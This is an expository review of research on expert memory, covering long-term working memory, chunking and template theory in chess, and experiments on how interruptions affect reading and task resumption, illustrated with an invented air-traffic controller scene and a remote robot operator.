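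Recency is likely to fail after an interruption, when the controller needs it most. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma explain that the stored information becomes less active during an interruption, which makes recency harder to use as a cue even though the structures in long-term memory remain intact. A minute after the change, 9,000 is clearly the newer number, but after a long phone call both may feel like numbers from a while ago. Delaney expects the most trouble after extremely long interruptions and when someone has studied many similar scenes in a row, as chess players do in some experiments.

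Elaboration takes more effort but should be more reliable. It also preserves the old value, which the controller may still need if 7,000 feet remains the eventual goal. Neither method helps with a change the controller never noticed, such as a pilot drifting off the assigned altitude during the phone call.

### What LTWM requires

Experts do not have LTWM for everything they do, even at work. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma compiled a list of the conditions for it from the 1995 paper and related research.

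Long-term working memory (LTWM) takes consistent and deliberate practice to develop, though the amount needed seems to vary enormously. SF trained for hundreds of hours. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite an experiment by Edwards and Gronlund in which, after only six trials, people's memory withstood interruption much as LTWM would. But the items always came in the same order, which may have given people a ready-made set of cues.

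Practice matters partly because people have to store information as fast as it arrives, as SF and Rajan did. A controller who manages well with ten aircraft might fall behind with fifteen and forget instructions that would have been easy to remember with ten.

The material also has to mean something to the person. In a classic type of experiment, people see a list of words and answer a question about each one. They remember a word better if asked whether it refers to an animal than if asked whether it is in capital letters. Practice and time can make up for a lack of meaning, as they do when people memorise random digits, but it takes a lot of both. The material must also have some regularity, or the person can't organise the cues.

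When these conditions hold, people store information as a by-product of doing the task. Hambrick reports that skilled people remember as much in a surprise memory test as in one they expect. Ericsson (2000) argues in *How experts' adaptations to representative task demands account for the expertise effect* that experts do better on memory tests because of skills they developed to meet the real-time demands of their usual work.

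Even if storage is a by-product of understanding, it still depends on attention. Delaney describes a 2012 study by McVay and Kane, which found that people with a higher working memory capacity understood texts better because their minds wandered less. This fits LTWM theory, according to which readers store a text as long as they are processing it. It also suggests that an experienced operator who watches a smoothly running robot while thinking about something else may store almost nothing.

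LTWM works only in the field where it was acquired. A chess master's working memory is enormous for chess but ordinary for shopping lists. Ericsson and Kintsch took this to mean that differences in working memory come from learning rather than from a fixed capacity, and they thought that practice at reading might explain why some people do better on tests that combine reading with memory. Later evidence counts against attributing these differences to learning alone. Delaney notes that memory tests that involve hardly any reading also predict how well people understand texts. Kellogg, in *Long-term Working Memory in Text Production*, had 80 students write about baseball and found that verbal ability and knowledge of the game each contributed separately to the quality of their writing.

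### An illustration: the controller answers the phone

This invented scene shows how the steps would fit together if the theory is right. A controller has a dozen aircraft on the screen. Flight 214 is coming in to land and has permission to descend to 7,000 feet. Flight 61 has just taken off, is climbing to 8,000 feet, and will cross 214's path in about three minutes. The controller realises that 214 would descend through Flight 61's altitude, and tells 214's pilot to stop at 9,000 feet until the two have crossed.

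**Encoding.** The controller has worked out a short plan, which is to keep 214 above 61 and then bring 214 down to 7,000. The controller makes no effort to memorise it. Long practice has given them a set of cues for every flight, such as its call sign, altitude and next instruction, and the plan becomes attached to these. It also becomes attached to a situation the controller has met hundreds of times, in which an arriving aircraft has to wait above a departing one. "214 and 61" stays briefly in short-term memory as a cue, and then the controller turns to another pair of aircraft.

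A colleague in the neighbouring sector phones, wanting to send three flights around a thunderstorm, and the controller spends 40 seconds comparing routes and answering questions. The controller can't rehearse anything during the call, so the plan for 214 and the cue both disappear from short-term memory.

**Reinstatement.** The controller hangs up and looks at the screen. In Oulasvirta and Saariluoma's account, people first return to the task and its usual strategies, then retrieve the information associated with them. Here the task is to check each flight for its next instruction, and the call sign on the screen replaces the lost cue, so the controller can recall the plan. If the estimate of 400 milliseconds applies to each flight, recalling the plans for all twelve takes several seconds. The controller remembers both 7,000 and 9,000, and after the phone call neither feels much more recent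 than the other, but in the plan 214 waits at 9,000 and then goes to 7,000. The controller checks on the screen that 61 has passed and tells 214 to continue its descent.

If the phone had rung while the controller was still working out whether the paths would cross, they would have had no stable result to store and would have had to start again. A trainee who had stored "214 at 9,000" without the reason would have remembered the number correctly but not known what to do next.

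Suppose a second controller had sat down at the screen just as the call ended. Even with no memory of 214, they would see an arriving aircraft level at 9,000 feet and a departing one just below it, and with enough experience they might guess the plan at once. The first controller might also have guessed the plan from the screen, without retrieving anything from three minutes earlier. Resuming a task quickly and correctly is therefore weak evidence for LTWM unless researchers can rule out that the expert just recognised a familiar pattern.

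## Chunks, schemas and templates: the dispute over what experts have stored

The controller could have guessed the plan for Flight 214 because arriving aircraft often wait above departing ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of informed guess since at least 1932, when Frederic Bartlett published *Remembering*. Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story after various delays, and they kept replacing unfamiliar details with familiar ones, such as canoes with boats and seal hunting with fishing. He concluded that people partly rebuild a story from their organised past experience, which he called a schema.

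Bartlett left open what a schema contains and how anyone finds the right one in time to use it. In the 1970s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed that machines could represent knowledge in frames, whose open slots hold default values until better information replaces them. A kitchen frame, for example, would include a sink by default. Template theory later applied the idea of slots to chess, which has supplied most of the evidence about how quickly experts can use such knowledge.

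### Five seconds with a chess position

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. To his surprise, the best players found better moves without looking further ahead or considering more options. He suspected that they saw more in the position from the start, so he showed players unfamiliar positions for a few seconds and had them rebuild the positions from memory. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that a grandmaster placed 93 percent of the pieces correctly after two to five seconds. The weakest participant, still a strong club player, placed barely half correctly.

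In 1973 William Chase, who later trained SF, and Herbert Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner, showing each position for five seconds. According to Ericsson, the master recalled about 16 pieces from positions in real games, while beginners recalled four or five. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players recalled about four. The master's advantage therefore seemed to depend on the pieces being arranged as they might be in a real game.

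For a robot operator, this task is closer to taking over an unseen scene than to returning to one they have seen before. The master had never seen the position, yet took in most of it within seconds.

Chase and Simon looked for an explanation in the pauses players made as they put the pieces back. They defined a chunk as a run of pieces placed less than two seconds apart. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend one another, stand close together or share a colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause had much less in common. Gobet and Simon (1998) repeated the work with more players in *Expert Chess Memory* and found the same pattern.

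Chunking theory, which Chase and Simon built on these results, holds that a master has learned a huge number of chunks, which Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated at between 10,000 and 100,000. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a master who glances at a position for five seconds has to rely on chunks already in long-term memory. The master recognises these and keeps a pointer to each in short-term memory, which has room for about seven. This limit fits the result for Chase and Simon's master, since 16 pieces in chunks of two or three make six or seven chunks. Chunks also bring plausible moves to mind, which would explain why strong players often see a good move at once.

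The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that 2,500 chunks might be enough if each described how pieces relate to one another but not where they stand on the board. Players should then recognise a pattern just as easily when it is shifted by a few squares. But players recalled less when researchers shifted the pieces or mirrored the position, which suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares.

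Other results were harder for the theory to explain. Interruptions did little harm to recall, though they should have emptied short-term memory. Players could also remember several positions at once. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed players up to five boards for five seconds each. The proportion of pieces they recalled fell with every extra board, but the total was more than the original chunking theory allowed. One master learned, with long practice and a mnemonic technique, to rebuild nine boards and placed as many as 160 pieces correctly.

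### How a template works

Gobet and Simon answered that some chunks can develop into templates when their patterns keep turning up in a player's games and study. A template is a schema with a fixed core and open slots that the player can fill quickly. Their computer program, CHREST, implements the theory so that researchers can test it. It is a variant of EPAM, a model of perception and memory that Edward Feigenbaum first programmed in 1959.

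CHREST recognises patterns with a discrimination network, which works rather like a game of twenty questions. Each node holds a test of what is in view, and the result determines which node comes next. In the chess version, every test checks the next piece and its square. A test takes about 10 milliseconds. When no tests remain, the program has reached a chunk. If many branches below a chunk test the same square or the same type of piece, the program creates a slot for it, because that detail evidently varies from game to game.

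The following template comes from *Five Seconds or Sixty?* by Gobet and Simon. Letters label the columns of the board, and numbers label the rows, starting from White's side.

| Part of the template | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Core, always the same | pawns on c4, e4, f3, g2 and h2; bishop on e3; knight on c3 | pawns on c6, d6, f7 and g6; knight on c5; bishop on g7 |
| Slots filled from this position | king on g1; rook on e1; bishop on f1 | knight on d7; pawn on b7 |

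Suppose the program looks at g7. It sees everything within two squares, including the black bishop and the pawns on f7 and g6. It follows these through its network to a small chunk and places a pointer to that chunk in short-term memory, which in this model holds three visual chunks instead of seven. Further tests below the chunk concern other squares, perhaps d6 and c4, so the program looks there next. After enough matches, it reaches the template. A human player might then say that the position comes from a King's Indian Defence, a common opening.

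The template's core supplies 13 pieces. Each slot takes 250 milliseconds to fill, so adding the other five pieces takes about a second and a quarter, whereas the program would need eight seconds to learn one new chunk. One entry in short-term memory then represents all 18 pieces. Eight more slots remain open, including one for whatever stands on d4. The template can also lead to plans and likely moves.

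This template came from a network of 300,000 chunks, well above the earlier estimate of how many a master knows. Templates make recall fast, but they take years to build.

An operator could also have templates for street scenes. A template for a van being unloaded might have a core containing the van, the ramp and the absent driver, with slots for the height of the kerb and which side has room to pass. With this template, the operator could take in an unfamiliar pavement quickly, provided that such scenes look enough alike.

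Gobet and Simon tested the timing by showing positions to 20 players for 1 to 60 seconds. They summarised the results with the equation *P* = 100 − *B*e^(−*c*(*t* − 1)), where *P* is the percentage of pieces recalled after *t* seconds. The value 100 − *B* is the percentage a player recalls after one second, and *c* is how fast the player picks up the rest.

| Players | Real positions: recalled after 1 second | Real positions: *c* | Random positions: recalled after 1 second | Random positions: *c* |
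|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 71% | 0.435 | 19% | 0.018 |
| 8 players one grade lower | 34% | 0.074 | 15% | 0.012 |
| 7 strong club players | 25% | 0.033 | 9% | 0.006 |

After one second, the masters did nearly as well as the club players did after 30 seconds. Players at every level usually recalled three or four chunks, but the masters' largest chunks were much larger. Chase and Simon may have missed this because their players used real pieces, while Gobet and Simon's used a computer mouse. Someone can pick up only about six pieces at a time, and the pause to pick up more would have split one large chunk into two.

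CHREST reproduced these results closely. However, the masters' value of *c* is uncertain because it comes from only five people, who differed a good deal at ten seconds. The large gap after one second is stronger evidence, since one second leaves little time for anything except recognition.

Richman and colleagues built EPAM-IV, a model from the same family, to simulate DD's digit span. They gave it a retrieval structure made of slots that take 200 milliseconds to fill, and its network stores the running times DD knew. In Delaney's example, the model can learn to identify four digits starting with 464 as a ten-mile time of 46 minutes and forty-something seconds. The model simulated how DD's span grew over several years and how he recalled a session's digits afterwards. Richman and colleagues distinguish the retrieval structure DD built on purpose, which contains only slots, from a chess player's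 templates, which also contain knowledge of familiar positions and develop through play and study.

### Gobet's case against LTWM

LTWM theory also relies on patterns and schemas, so the dispute is about what else experts need. For chess, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed a retrieval structure that matches the 64 squares of the board. They counted chess among their most compelling evidence, but Gobet argued in his 2000 critique that it counts against the theory.

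Gobet objected, among other things, that the 1995 paper doesn't define "pattern" or "schema", or say how long it takes to store a cue or whether cues fade. It also uses "retrieval structure" for three different things: SF's system, a reader's network of the text, and lasting knowledge of a field. He therefore thought it impossible to tell what the theory predicts for chess.

He tried two interpretations. In the first, masters store each piece on its own square of the mental board. To recall 25 pieces after five seconds, they would have to store one every 200 milliseconds, whereas all the other experts in the 1995 paper had at least a second for each item. A mental board should also work for random positions, because the squares are the same whatever stands on them, but masters recall an average of only 5.5 out of 25 pieces after a brief look at a random position.

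More time improves masters' recall of random positions less than the theory suggests. They recall at most 70 percent of a position after studying it for a minute, and about 60 percent when an experimenter dictates the pieces at one every two seconds. SF heard random digits twice as fast and could turn nearly all of them into something meaningful, but chess masters evidently cannot do this with random pieces.

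The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found an even larger gap when he dictated whole games to masters who never saw a board. After 30 moves, counting each side's moves separately, they could locate more than 90 percent of the pieces, even when the moves were random but legal. When the random moves could also be illegal, recall dropped to about 20 percent. Updating a mental board should be no harder after an illegal move than after a legal one. Saariluoma proposed that recall dropped because illegal moves soon produce positions with no familiar patterns.

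Chess players remember a position better if they see or hear its pieces in natural groups than column by column or in random order. But the waiter JC was just as accurate when his customers ordered out of turn, so chess players seem to lack the kind of memory structure he had.

Alternatively, masters might attach whole patterns to the retrieval structure instead of single pieces. This fits the results much better, but it means that recognizing patterns explains most of the masters' performance. If a master needs to keep track of only a few large patterns, ordinary short-term memory can hold them, and the retrieval structure is not needed to explain the results.

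The best evidence for a mental board comes from PS, a player just below master level. Ericsson and his colleague William Oliver showed him a position for five seconds, then named squares at random and asked what stood on each. He was right 96 percent of the time and took about 1.4 seconds per square. Gobet accepted that a retrieval structure could explain this kind of access, but noted that the theory leaves out how a player gets from a remembered pattern to the contents of a single square.

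PS was also slower when he had to switch between positions. After memorising two, he answered in just over a second when the questions stayed with one board, but took 2.4 seconds when they alternated between the boards at random. After a change of board, he needed about three questions to regain his speed. He was only one player, but an operator who alternates between two stalled robots might well lose time in the same way.

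### Cues or slots

Ericsson and Kintsch (2000), in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots*, objected to comparing LTWM with template theory. They described LTWM as a general framework for how experts in many fields extend their working memory, and template theory as a detailed mechanism for one kind of performance, such as recalling chess positions. The two had developed separately to explain different things, and they argued that comparing them required questionable guesses about what each would predict outside its own domain.

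Gobet (2000), in *Retrieval structures and schemata*, answered Ericsson and Kintsch's reply point by point. They had explained that they meant to exclude experiments on expert memory unless good memory defined the expertise, as it does for SF. Gobet welcomed the clarification but pointed out that readers could easily have understood the 1995 paper otherwise. Under the narrower claim, the results with random boards don't count against LTWM, but good recall of ordinary positions no longer supports it either, so the theory has to rely on evidence about how players plan and choose moves.

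Ericsson and Kintsch also rejected slots, because in their theory a location is only a cue and holds nothing. Delaney considers this the main difference between the theories, because LTWM depends on learned skills for storing information, whereas template theory depends on knowledge structures that a person can fill in. Ericsson and Kintsch also argued that slots can store only separate elements, such as single digits. Gobet called this incorrect, since a slot can hold a whole chunk. He added that models with slots closely fit the data on digit span and chess, while LTWM theory still lacked a definition of a schema.

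The difference between slots and cues could matter when a fact changes. On the simplest reading, a slot holds one value, so a new altitude of 9,000 feet replaces the old 7,000. A cue stays linked to both numbers, so the controller needs some way to tell which is current. SF sometimes recalled a group of digits from the previous list, which seems to favour cues. This evidence is not decisive, because a model with slots can also keep an older record elsewhere in long-term memory, and EPAM-IV links each group to its meaning as well as its location.

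### Good recall without good play

Ericsson and Kintsch also doubted that recalling positions has much to do with playing well. Their evidence was the woman who learned to memorise chess positions in under 50 hours. Ericsson, who ran the study with Harris, calls her BB. She was a student who knew little about chess beyond the names of the pieces and how they moved. In each of 43 training sessions she saw about ten positions for five seconds each.

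BB recalled 18 percent of the pieces at first, like any beginner, and 67 percent by the end of the training, compared with 64 percent for Chase and Simon's master. Her recall of random positions stayed between 13 and 16 percent throughout, so what she had learned was specific to real positions. Counting backwards straight after seeing a position made no significant difference to her recall, which suggests that she was not relying on short-term memory.

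She had found her own way to divide up the board. She noted which pieces were still on their starting squares, looked for diagonal lines of pawns, and gave arrangements names such as "half candlestick". On average she found four patterns of about four pieces in each position. The patterns she used most were also the most common in games between masters. But she never described one piece as attacking or defending another, so she had no basis for choosing a move.

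Gobet replied that she had learned only a small part of what a master knows, which includes templates and the links from patterns to moves, and had made up for the rest with everyday knowledge. His explanation is plausible, and it implies that people can score equally well on the same memory test with very different knowledge. An operator might therefore be able to say exactly where the van and the scooters are without knowing which way to steer.

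Experienced players seem to remember positions because they think about the game. Ericsson describes an experiment by Lane and Robertson in which good players either chose the best move in a position or counted the pieces on light and dark squares. Those who chose a move remembered the position equally well whether or not they expected a memory test. Those who counted did much worse when the test was a surprise than when they expected it.

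### Regularities that matter to the goal

In 1998 Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang argued that theories of this kind should have started with the material being recalled. Memory is the skill itself for someone like SF, but a recall test is an artificial task for a chess player, and they did not think that existing theories of memory processes explained why experts do well on it. Their constraint attunement hypothesis holds that the expert advantage depends on how many goal-relevant regularities the material contains and how well the expert has learned to notice them. Real chess positions are full of such regularities because both players are trying to win.

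In an experiment by Coughlin and Patel, doctors heard a patient's symptoms in scrambled order, and their recall suffered when the order in which the symptoms had appeared mattered for the diagnosis. The hypothesis explains this result easily, since scrambling removed a regularity that the doctors use. Gobet notes that Vicente and Wang used the result against LTWM, because Ericsson and Kintsch had cited experts' recall of scrambled material as strong evidence for retrieval structures.

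Ericsson, Vimla Patel and Kintsch responded to the constraint attunement hypothesis in 2000 by pointing to experts' adaptation to their usual work. If this adaptation explains experts' recall, noticing the right regularities is one result of it, and a theory still has to explain how experts store what they notice. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise effects in memory recall*, replied in defence of chunking and template theory. According to Vicente (2000), in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, both replies also claimed that the hypothesis was not new.

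These accounts partly answer different questions. Vicente and Wang wanted to use the structure of the material to predict how large the expert advantage would be, a question their critics' theories do not directly address. But someone who knows only that the advantage should be large cannot tell whether it will survive an interruption or how long a newcomer will take to acquire it.

Random positions do allow a direct test. Researchers usually make them by rearranging the pieces from a real game, which preserves a little of the game's structure. In a later experiment with 36 chess players, researchers also chose the pieces at random. This left almost nothing relevant to winning, so the hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear, but better players still recalled more. Chunking theory and template theory both predict a small advantage here, because familiar groups of two or three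 pieces sometimes occur by chance, and players who know more groups will recognise more of them.

For years, textbooks reported that experts lose their advantage when the material is random. Chase and Simon had tested only three people, too few to detect a small difference. A later meta-analysis of results on random material from several fields concluded that experts owe part of their superiority to having more small memory structures, in addition to their high-level knowledge.

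The table compares the predictions. The entries for LTWM follow Gobet's interpretation of the 1995 paper, which Ericsson and Kintsch dispute.

| Test | Chunking theory | Template theory | LTWM | Constraint attunement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real position, seen briefly | up to seven small chunks | three or four chunks, some very large | good recall, by an unspecified route | large expert advantage | masters recall about 70% after one second, in a few large chunks |
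| Random position | small expert advantage | small expert advantage | large advantage if there is enough time | no advantage once every relevant regularity is gone | small advantage |
| Several positions in a row | about seven small chunks in total | about four positions, with one template for each | several positions, with no stated limit | no specific prediction | most players struggle beyond four or five |
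| Pieces presented out of their natural groups | worse recall | worse recall | no harm | worse recall if this hides relevant regularities | worse recall |

Template theory does best in these tests, but its creators designed it for chess recall and already knew some of the results. Researchers have tested it much less on scenes that keep changing.

Even in chess, experts may rely on more than familiar arrangements of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes research by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that experts also draw on strategic knowledge. Two positions can require the same strategy without looking alike, so a template based on where the pieces stand would not connect them. Gobet and Simon give another example, from a study in which players could ask questions about a position before seeing it. Novices asked where single pieces were, while experts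 asked how the game had reached this point, where it was heading and what the plans were. An operator who takes over an unseen robot needs to ask much the same questions as the experts.

Quick recognition can also mislead. Delaney cites a finding by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet that the templates chess masters activate when they first analyse a position can constrain their later thinking. Likewise, an operator who immediately recognises an unloading van may start steering around the ramp even though the robot stopped for another reason.

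## Experiments on interruption: what is kept and what is lost

An operator who works out the scene around a stalled robot at a glance may make the same next move as one who remembers it from two minutes earlier. To tell memory from quick recognition, researchers interrupt people partway through a task, have them do something that needs their full attention, often mental arithmetic, and then let them resume. The interruption should clear the task out of short-term memory. If people can still carry on as before, they must have kept what they needed somewhere else or be able to work it out again. Ericsson and Kintsch recommended interruption as a test for long-term working memory (LTWM), and some of their main evidence comes from it.

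After an interruption, people may remember or understand less, which lowers their accuracy, and they may take longer to resume the task. Researchers measure this delay as the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the resumed task. The two harms don't always occur together. For example, a controller might recall every instruction correctly but only after ten seconds, a delay that could be dangerous.

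### A stored result, a pointer or a fading goal

If LTWM theory is right, skilled people have already stored the results of their thinking when they are interrupted, so the difficulty of the interrupting task should matter little. Interruptions should cause trouble mainly when people had too little time to store anything or find no cue when they return.

The pointer account extends chunking theory from chess positions to unfinished tasks. Someone who breaks off a task keeps a pointer to it in short-term memory. The pointer takes up only one place, however much it leads to, but it fades within about 30 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it. Checking multiplications as fast as possible prevents rehearsal, so people who do this during an interruption should forget parts of the task. But evidence against rehearsed pointers would not refute template theory as a whole, because a template's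 slots also let a player store new details in long-term memory.

A third possibility is that the memory stays where it is but becomes less active. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) developed this idea for unfinished goals, treating them as ordinary memories that people can forget. Many computer models of problem solving instead kept goals in a stack, with older goals intact beneath the newest, which Altmann and Trafton thought made goals far too easy to remember. In their model, each memory has a level of activation that rises when the person uses the memory and falls with time. When people ask themselves what they were doing, they recall whichever goal is most active at that moment.

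The standard equation for activation is *B* = ln(Σ *t*^−0.5). Each *t* is the number of seconds since one use of the memory, and Σ adds the terms for all its uses. Suppose the operator thinks "go around the van on the left" only once before the second robot needs attention. One second after the thought, 1^−0.5 is 1, so *B* = ln 1 = 0. After 30 seconds, 30^−0.5 is about 0.183, so *B* is about ln 0.183 = −1.70.

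Altmann and Trafton set the threshold for retrieval at zero, so the operator normally cannot recall the plan after 30 seconds. Activation also fluctuates at random. With the amount of noise in their simulation, the operator would recall the plan in about three of every thousand attempts.

A little extra attention beforehand changes this a lot. Altmann and Trafton estimate that people can use a goal about ten times in one second if they do nothing else. In the table, those ten uses count as simultaneous.

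| Time since the operator had the thought | Activation after one use | Activation after ten uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 2.30 |
| 30 seconds | −1.70 | 0.60 |
| 60 seconds | −2.05 | 0.26 |
| 120 seconds | −2.39 | −0.09 |

One second of concentration would keep the plan above the threshold for 100 seconds, which is not quite enough for an operator who is away for two minutes. The operator could concentrate for longer, but a goal that is too strong interferes with later goals. Altmann and Trafton modelled this trade-off for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between three pegs and form a new goal about every seven seconds. Strengthening each goal for one to two seconds worked best in the model. People spent about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that needed planning, which leaves some time for the planning itself.

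A cue can also make an old goal active again if the person paid attention to the cue and the goal together before the interruption. If the operator was looking at the scooters while deciding to go left, seeing them again may bring the plan back. This makes the model more like LTWM than the word "decay" suggests, since in both theories people can use a cue to recover a task long after it has left short-term memory. The theories differ more clearly on the effect of an interruption's length. Decay should make people slower to resume after longer interruptions, whereas LTWM theory gives no obvious reason for this as long as a good cue is available.

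### Chess players and readers

In 1976 Neil Charness interrupted chess players who had just seen a position. Delaney reports that most interruptions did no harm, while long ones that demanded a lot of attention had a small but reliable effect. Blindfold players, who may follow up to ten games without seeing a board, show a similar pattern. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite evidence that another task involving mental images disrupts their play if they do it at the same time, but not if they do it afterwards. SF's memory for digits was also vulnerable mainly while he was still coding them.

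These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that players have to keep refreshing a pointer. They also show that some of a stored position can be lost, which became important when researchers later argued over small losses in reading.

In a series of studies in the 1980s, Murray Glanzer and his colleagues interrupted readers after each sentence of a paragraph by having them read an unrelated sentence or solve an arithmetic problem. These readers took 300 to 400 milliseconds longer to read the next sentence of the paragraph, but understood the text as well as readers who weren't interrupted. Glanzer thought that readers kept a word-for-word record of what they had just read and used it to resume the text. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that readers had stored the meaning, and that the delay was the time needed to retrieve that meaning once.

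To decide between these explanations, McNamara and Kintsch gave 72 students paragraphs on familiar subjects, such as body fat, or unfamiliar ones, such as Fourier transformations. A word-for-word record should be equally useful whether or not the reader knows the subject, but stored meaning depends on understanding. They interrupted the students either after each sentence or in the middle of it, usually between the subject and the verb, where the reader has no complete thought to store. In the control condition, students did all the interrupting tasks after the paragraph.

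The table shows how much longer students took to read a sentence than they did in the control condition.

| Text and interrupting task | Interrupted after each sentence | Interrupted in mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text, unrelated sentence | 0.41 s | 0.54 s |
| Familiar text, arithmetic | 1.00 s | 1.13 s |
| Unfamiliar text, unrelated sentence | 0.25 s | 1.26 s |
| Unfamiliar text, arithmetic | 0.86 s | 1.78 s |

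The delays of 1.3 and 1.8 seconds came from interruptions in the middle of unfamiliar sentences. McNamara and Kintsch concluded that these readers had no retrieval structure and had to search their memory deliberately. The delays are consistent with other research suggesting that such a search takes one to two seconds, and are hard to explain with a word-for-word record.

The 0.41-second figure closely matches the estimate of 400 milliseconds for a single retrieval, but it comes from only one of the eight combinations. Arithmetic delayed readers by about a second even when they knew the subject and had finished the sentence. McNamara and Kintsch suggested that switching from arithmetic to reading takes a fixed extra time. That is reasonable, but it means the delay does not directly measure the time for one retrieval.

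Students recalled about as much with interruptions as without: 23 percent of the text in the control condition and 24 percent in each of the others. Even the readers who needed almost two extra seconds per sentence recovered what they needed. If McNamara and Kintsch had measured only recall, they would have missed the harm done by interrupting a sentence about Fourier transformations.

An operator interrupted while steering the robot around the van is in much the same position as a reader interrupted mid-sentence. Someone who knows the street and the robot well may lose half a second when they return, while someone new to both may have to work out what the manoeuvre was for. An important difference is that the street, unlike the page, will have changed in the meantime.

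### Thirty seconds of multiplication

The readers in these studies did only a short task between sentences. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma used longer interruptions to test LTWM against both rival accounts. In four experiments, 108 students read encyclopaedia-style texts in Finnish on subjects such as oil reserves and the French Revolution. A computer showed a headline and 11 sentences, one at a time. Halfway through, the students spent 30 seconds checking multiplications such as 8 × 8 = 64 before the text continued.

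Participants then had to decide whether the text had made certain claims. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma reworded the true claims so that remembering the exact words would help little. For the false claims, they chose well-known, plausible statements about the same subject. This guards against the problem with Zimny's stories about familiar routines, where readers could have guessed some answers from a schema. A student who remembered nothing about the text but knew a good deal about the French Revolution would probably accept the false claims as well as the true ones.

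Students could also answer "I don't know". If they had lost a pointer, they should have given this answer more often. If the memory had merely faded, they should also have had trouble telling what they had read from what they already knew, and accepted more false claims.

| Experiment | Time per sentence | Interruption | Average change in correct recognitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 seconds | a problem every 3 seconds | 0.00 |
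| 2, first group | 6 seconds | a problem every 3 seconds | +1.63 |
| 2, second group | 6 seconds | problems as fast as possible | +0.13 |
| 3 | 6 seconds | easy or hard problems | no reliable difference between easy and hard |
| 4 | 2.5 seconds | a problem every 3 seconds | −1.54 |

At six seconds per sentence, the interruption had no reliable effect on any of the measures, and the gain of 1.63 in the second experiment could easily be chance. Working faster made no difference either, although the students who set their own pace typically solved 17 problems instead of 10 and so had much less time to rehearse.

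They did, however, spend over a second longer on their first problem than the other group. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma considered whether this group had used the extra time to rehearse the text, but decided that a second was too short to run through six sentences or even a summary of them. But preserving a goal or a pointer doesn't require rehearsing all six sentences. Altmann and Trafton estimate that a second is enough to keep one goal retrievable for 30 seconds. The next sentence on the screen was about the same subject, so it could also have served as a cue. The experiment therefore counts against continuous rehearsal, but less clearly against Altmann and Trafton's model as a whole.

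The third experiment made the text harder to remember, to see whether students would start to rehearse. They had to imagine what each sentence described, repeat it to themselves, or check whether it contained exactly two letter p's. If they relied on rehearsal during the break, rapid, hard multiplications should have hurt their performance more than slow, easy ones, but they didn't. Every text in this experiment had an interruption, so the result doesn't show how students would have done without one.

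Interruptions did reduce memory in the fourth experiment, where each sentence stayed on the screen for only 2.5 seconds because volunteers in a pilot test had found two seconds too stressful. Students recognised fewer true claims and gave somewhat more "I don't know" answers, but they did not accept more false claims. According to LTWM theory, they had too little time to store what they read. A lost pointer would also explain the additional "I don't know" answers, but fading activation would not explain why students accepted no more false claims.

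Oulasvirta and Saariluoma then compared the losses for sentences read before and after the interruption. The interruption reduced correct recognitions by 1.25 for sentences after it and by a statistically unreliable 0.29 for those before it. They argued that this favours LTWM, because a lost pointer or a faded memory should mainly have affected the first half. On their account, students had stored the first half equally badly with or without an interruption, and then had trouble connecting the second half to it.

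This argument has three weaknesses. The researchers made the comparison after seeing the results and did not report a direct test of whether the two halves differed. LTWM theory could also have explained a loss in the first half, since hurried readers might have stored that half too weakly to retrieve it. Finally, a simpler explanation for the loss in the second half is that students ran short of reading time. If returning to a text after arithmetic takes about a second, as it did in McNamara and Kintsch's study, students lost much of the 2.5 seconds they had for the next sentence. At six seconds per sentence, they had time to catch up.

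If that is right, the same delay can show up as lost time or as lost information, depending on whether the situation changes in the meantime. A reader can resume a book where they stopped, but a pedestrian near a stalled robot may move before the operator is ready.

The earlier experiments found no effect, but they could have missed a loss smaller than the one in the fourth. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma calculated that the first two experiments each had a 67 percent chance of detecting a loss as large as that one. The chance that at least one of them would detect it was 1 − (1 − 0.67)², or 89 percent, so a loss of that size is unlikely at the slower pace.

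### When readers have to connect what they read

A true-or-false question about one claim is a modest test of understanding. In 2015, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues pointed out in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension* that readers could have answered each question in Glanzer's and Oulasvirta's studies from a single line of text. For example, one of Glanzer's questions asked for an ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter, which the passage gave in one sentence. A reader could recognise that sentence without having understood how the passage fits together.

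Foroughi and colleagues used passages from the SAT, an American university admissions test, with questions on matters such as the author's attitude or what the author implied. Each passage had four paragraphs. In the interrupted condition, students did 15 seconds of arithmetic between paragraphs. They could read and answer at their own speed.

In the first experiment, 24 students answered an average of 10.8 of 16 questions correctly without interruptions and 9.04 with them. No student did better with interruptions. The second experiment used both kinds of question, with eight questions per passage, and the third added a condition in which the screen went blank for 15 seconds before each interruption.

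| Average correct out of 8 | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption after a 15-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, experiment 2 | 5.42 | 4.38 | not tested |
| Recognition, experiment 2 | 6.50 | 6.46 | not tested |
| Comprehension, experiment 3 | 5.63 | 4.54 | 5.58 |

Recognition did not decline in either experiment, which agrees with the earlier studies. Comprehension fell by about one question in eight, and the pause restored it almost completely.

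Foroughi and colleagues concluded that readers need the temporary part of working memory to understand a text. Connecting the ideas in a passage takes longer than recognising them later, so the interruption came while readers were still making those connections, and the pause let them finish. The researchers also noted that readers may instead have used the pause to make a "mental bookmark", a cue to help them find their place again.

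The benefit of the pause is compatible with LTWM theory, because readers who were still thinking when the interruption came had no stable result to store. But the experiments contradict the stronger claim from 1995 that readers can stop for more than 30 seconds without any visible effect on comprehension.

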